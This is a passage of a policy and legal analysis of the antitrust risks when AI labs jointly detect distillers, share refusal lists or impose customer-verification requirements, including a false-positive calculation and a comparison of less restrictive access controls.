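Two old Supreme Court cases show where the legal line might fall. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some reserved it from several manufacturers for the same job and took the surplus when prices rose. The manufacturers shared details of these contracts, along with the names of customers who paid late. The Court found no violation because each manufacturer still decided for itself how to treat a customer.

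In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), lumber retailers circulated lists of wholesalers that also sold directly to the public. Although the retailers had not expressly promised to boycott anyone, the Court found an unlawful conspiracy because the natural purpose of the lists was to make retailers stop buying from the wholesalers named.

A company that distils models breaks the terms on which it got access, as the builders did, but it also competes with the firms that keep the list, as the wholesalers did. Sharing technical clues to detect deception therefore looks fairly safe, but a list of companies to refuse is much riskier, especially if it includes a competitor that has broken no terms. Press reports describe the labs sharing information for detection, but do not describe an agreed list of users to refuse.

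The labs could argue that distillers take advantage of their investment without paying for it. Courts have often accepted that preventing such free-riding benefits competition, so this defence is more promising than one based on the safety of outsiders. But the dress manufacturers in *Fashion Originators' Guild* also said they were fighting copyists, and they lost. The labs would be in a better position if each closed accounts that had abused its own service than if they agreed to refuse every customer of a suspected distiller.

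Mistakes also become more costly when labs share a list. Suppose 10,000 customers make heavy use of the labs' models and 20 of them are distillers. A detector catches 95 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

Distillers flagged: 0.95 × 20 = 19

Innocent customers flagged: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

About five in six of the flagged customers are innocent. A customer who loses an account at one lab can turn to another, but if all three labs close flagged accounts automatically, a start-up that was only running a large set of tests could lose access to every leading model at once. The labs could reduce both the harm and the legal risk if each treated a shared flag as a reason to investigate, heard the customer's explanation, and made its own decision.

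### Joint limits on new models

Better detection may not be enough to prevent distillation. If three labs have similar models, a distiller needs access to only one of them, so a lab that restricts a new model to trusted customers gains little unless the others do the same. Just Security acknowledges that coordinating these restrictions could look like an agreement to limit output, which courts may condemn under the per se rule.

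In a footnote in *Aspen*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that similar conduct by three independent competitors with the same combined market share would have been illegal outright. Three labs that jointly refused a customer would therefore lose much of the freedom each has to refuse alone. The footnote does not decide the question for AI, because the labs might have a convincing justification, which the ski company lacked.

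A shared list of approved customers would raise the same issue as a list of users to refuse. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a news service set up jointly by newspapers could not lawfully let its members obstruct the admission of their competitors. The Court observed in *Trinko* that such cases are easier to remedy than one company's refusal to deal, because a court can order the group to admit outsiders on equal terms. A court could do the same if SAFA approved customers jointly and let a lab veto a competing security firm.

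### A duty to verify every user

Requirement (d) does not name anyone to refuse. A closed-weight developer could comply by setting up accounts and identity checks, but a developer that publishes its weights could not comply however much it spent.

Some developers, such as Cohere, fall in between. Cohere knows which companies it sells to, even when they run its models on their own machines. It could comply if "customer" means the company, but probably not if it had to verify every employee's purpose in using the models. The labs could avoid excluding such developers by defining "customer" carefully.

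The requirement addresses a real hazard, since a model that can break into a computer network is more dangerous with some users than with others. But it is too broad, because it applies equally to someone who wants help with a letter and someone who wants to take over a server.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with safeguards in risky areas and reserves Mythos for vetted organisations. If Anthropic voted for requirement (d), a developer could ask why every user of every covered model needed a check that Anthropic did not consider necessary for Fable's users. If the labs began to verify all their own users and lost some sales as a result, their stated reason for the requirement would look more sincere, though the requirement might still be broader than necessary.

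Customer verification can fail as a safety measure because a criminal can steal an approved customer's password or lie about the purpose of the work. Chinese labs have used deception to gain access to US models, according to Just Security. The labs setting the standard would need evidence that identity checks stop a substantial share of misuse.

### Less restrictive ways to control access

An excluded developer could propose that hosting services check their own customers, or that developers verify only people who want to use a model's dangerous capabilities. The table compares these alternatives with requirement (d).

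| User | Requirement (d) | Checks by hosting services | Checks for dangerous abilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker who summarises files with a hosted model | Needs approval | Needs approval | No check |
| Security tester who attacks a client's network with permission, using a hosted model | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Hobbyist who wants to download a harmless model | Cannot get the model | No check | No check |
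| Person who wants to download a model with a dangerous new ability | Cannot get the model | No check | Cannot get the model |

Hosting services could check their customers, which would let developers go on publishing their weights. Many people who want to use a large open-weight model have to rent computers to run it, so a host could stop some of them from misusing it. These checks are also practical, since customers can already apply for Anthropic's security programme through accounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

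Suppose 100 people would misuse a certain model, 70 of them would rent it from a large host, and the host's checks would stop half of those, preventing 35 cases. Keeping the model unpublished might prevent nearly all 100 if nothing similar were available, but very few if the same people could download another model. The labs could therefore defend the stricter rule, keeping a model unpublished, only if the model added a serious new danger.

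Limiting checks to dangerous abilities would preserve most of the safety benefit for hosted models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) works this way. Customers do not need approval to review code or fix known flaws, but they may need it to test whether an attack works. Developers of open-weight models cannot separate users like this, because people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. If such a model has a dangerous new ability, requirement (d) has the same effect as requirement (a), and the release test described earlier would be the less restrictive alternative. Developers of all other open-weight models would have nothing to verify.

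Smaller firms also need a fair way to qualify. Anthropic's programme has offered three levels of access since October 2026, with published criteria for each. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest level with a government identity document. A small firm that tests clients' security can apply for the middle level if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days for the lowest level and two weeks for the middle one, though high demand has caused delays. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days.

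These rules answer much of Singh's complaint about unclear criteria and would be a useful model for SAFA, but they have weaknesses. A new company may have to wait a year to qualify by that route, and a firm needs separate approval before it can use the programme to serve clients. At the highest level, for work on systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews applications with the US government and sets no target date. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A standards body that adopted similar criteria should let someone independent of the labs hear appeals, because the applicant may compete with them.

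Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department could examine how long exclusive access should last and whether partners might use the model to improve their commercial products. It issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the process often takes months. During that time, a small security firm might lose its clients to a competitor with access to the model.
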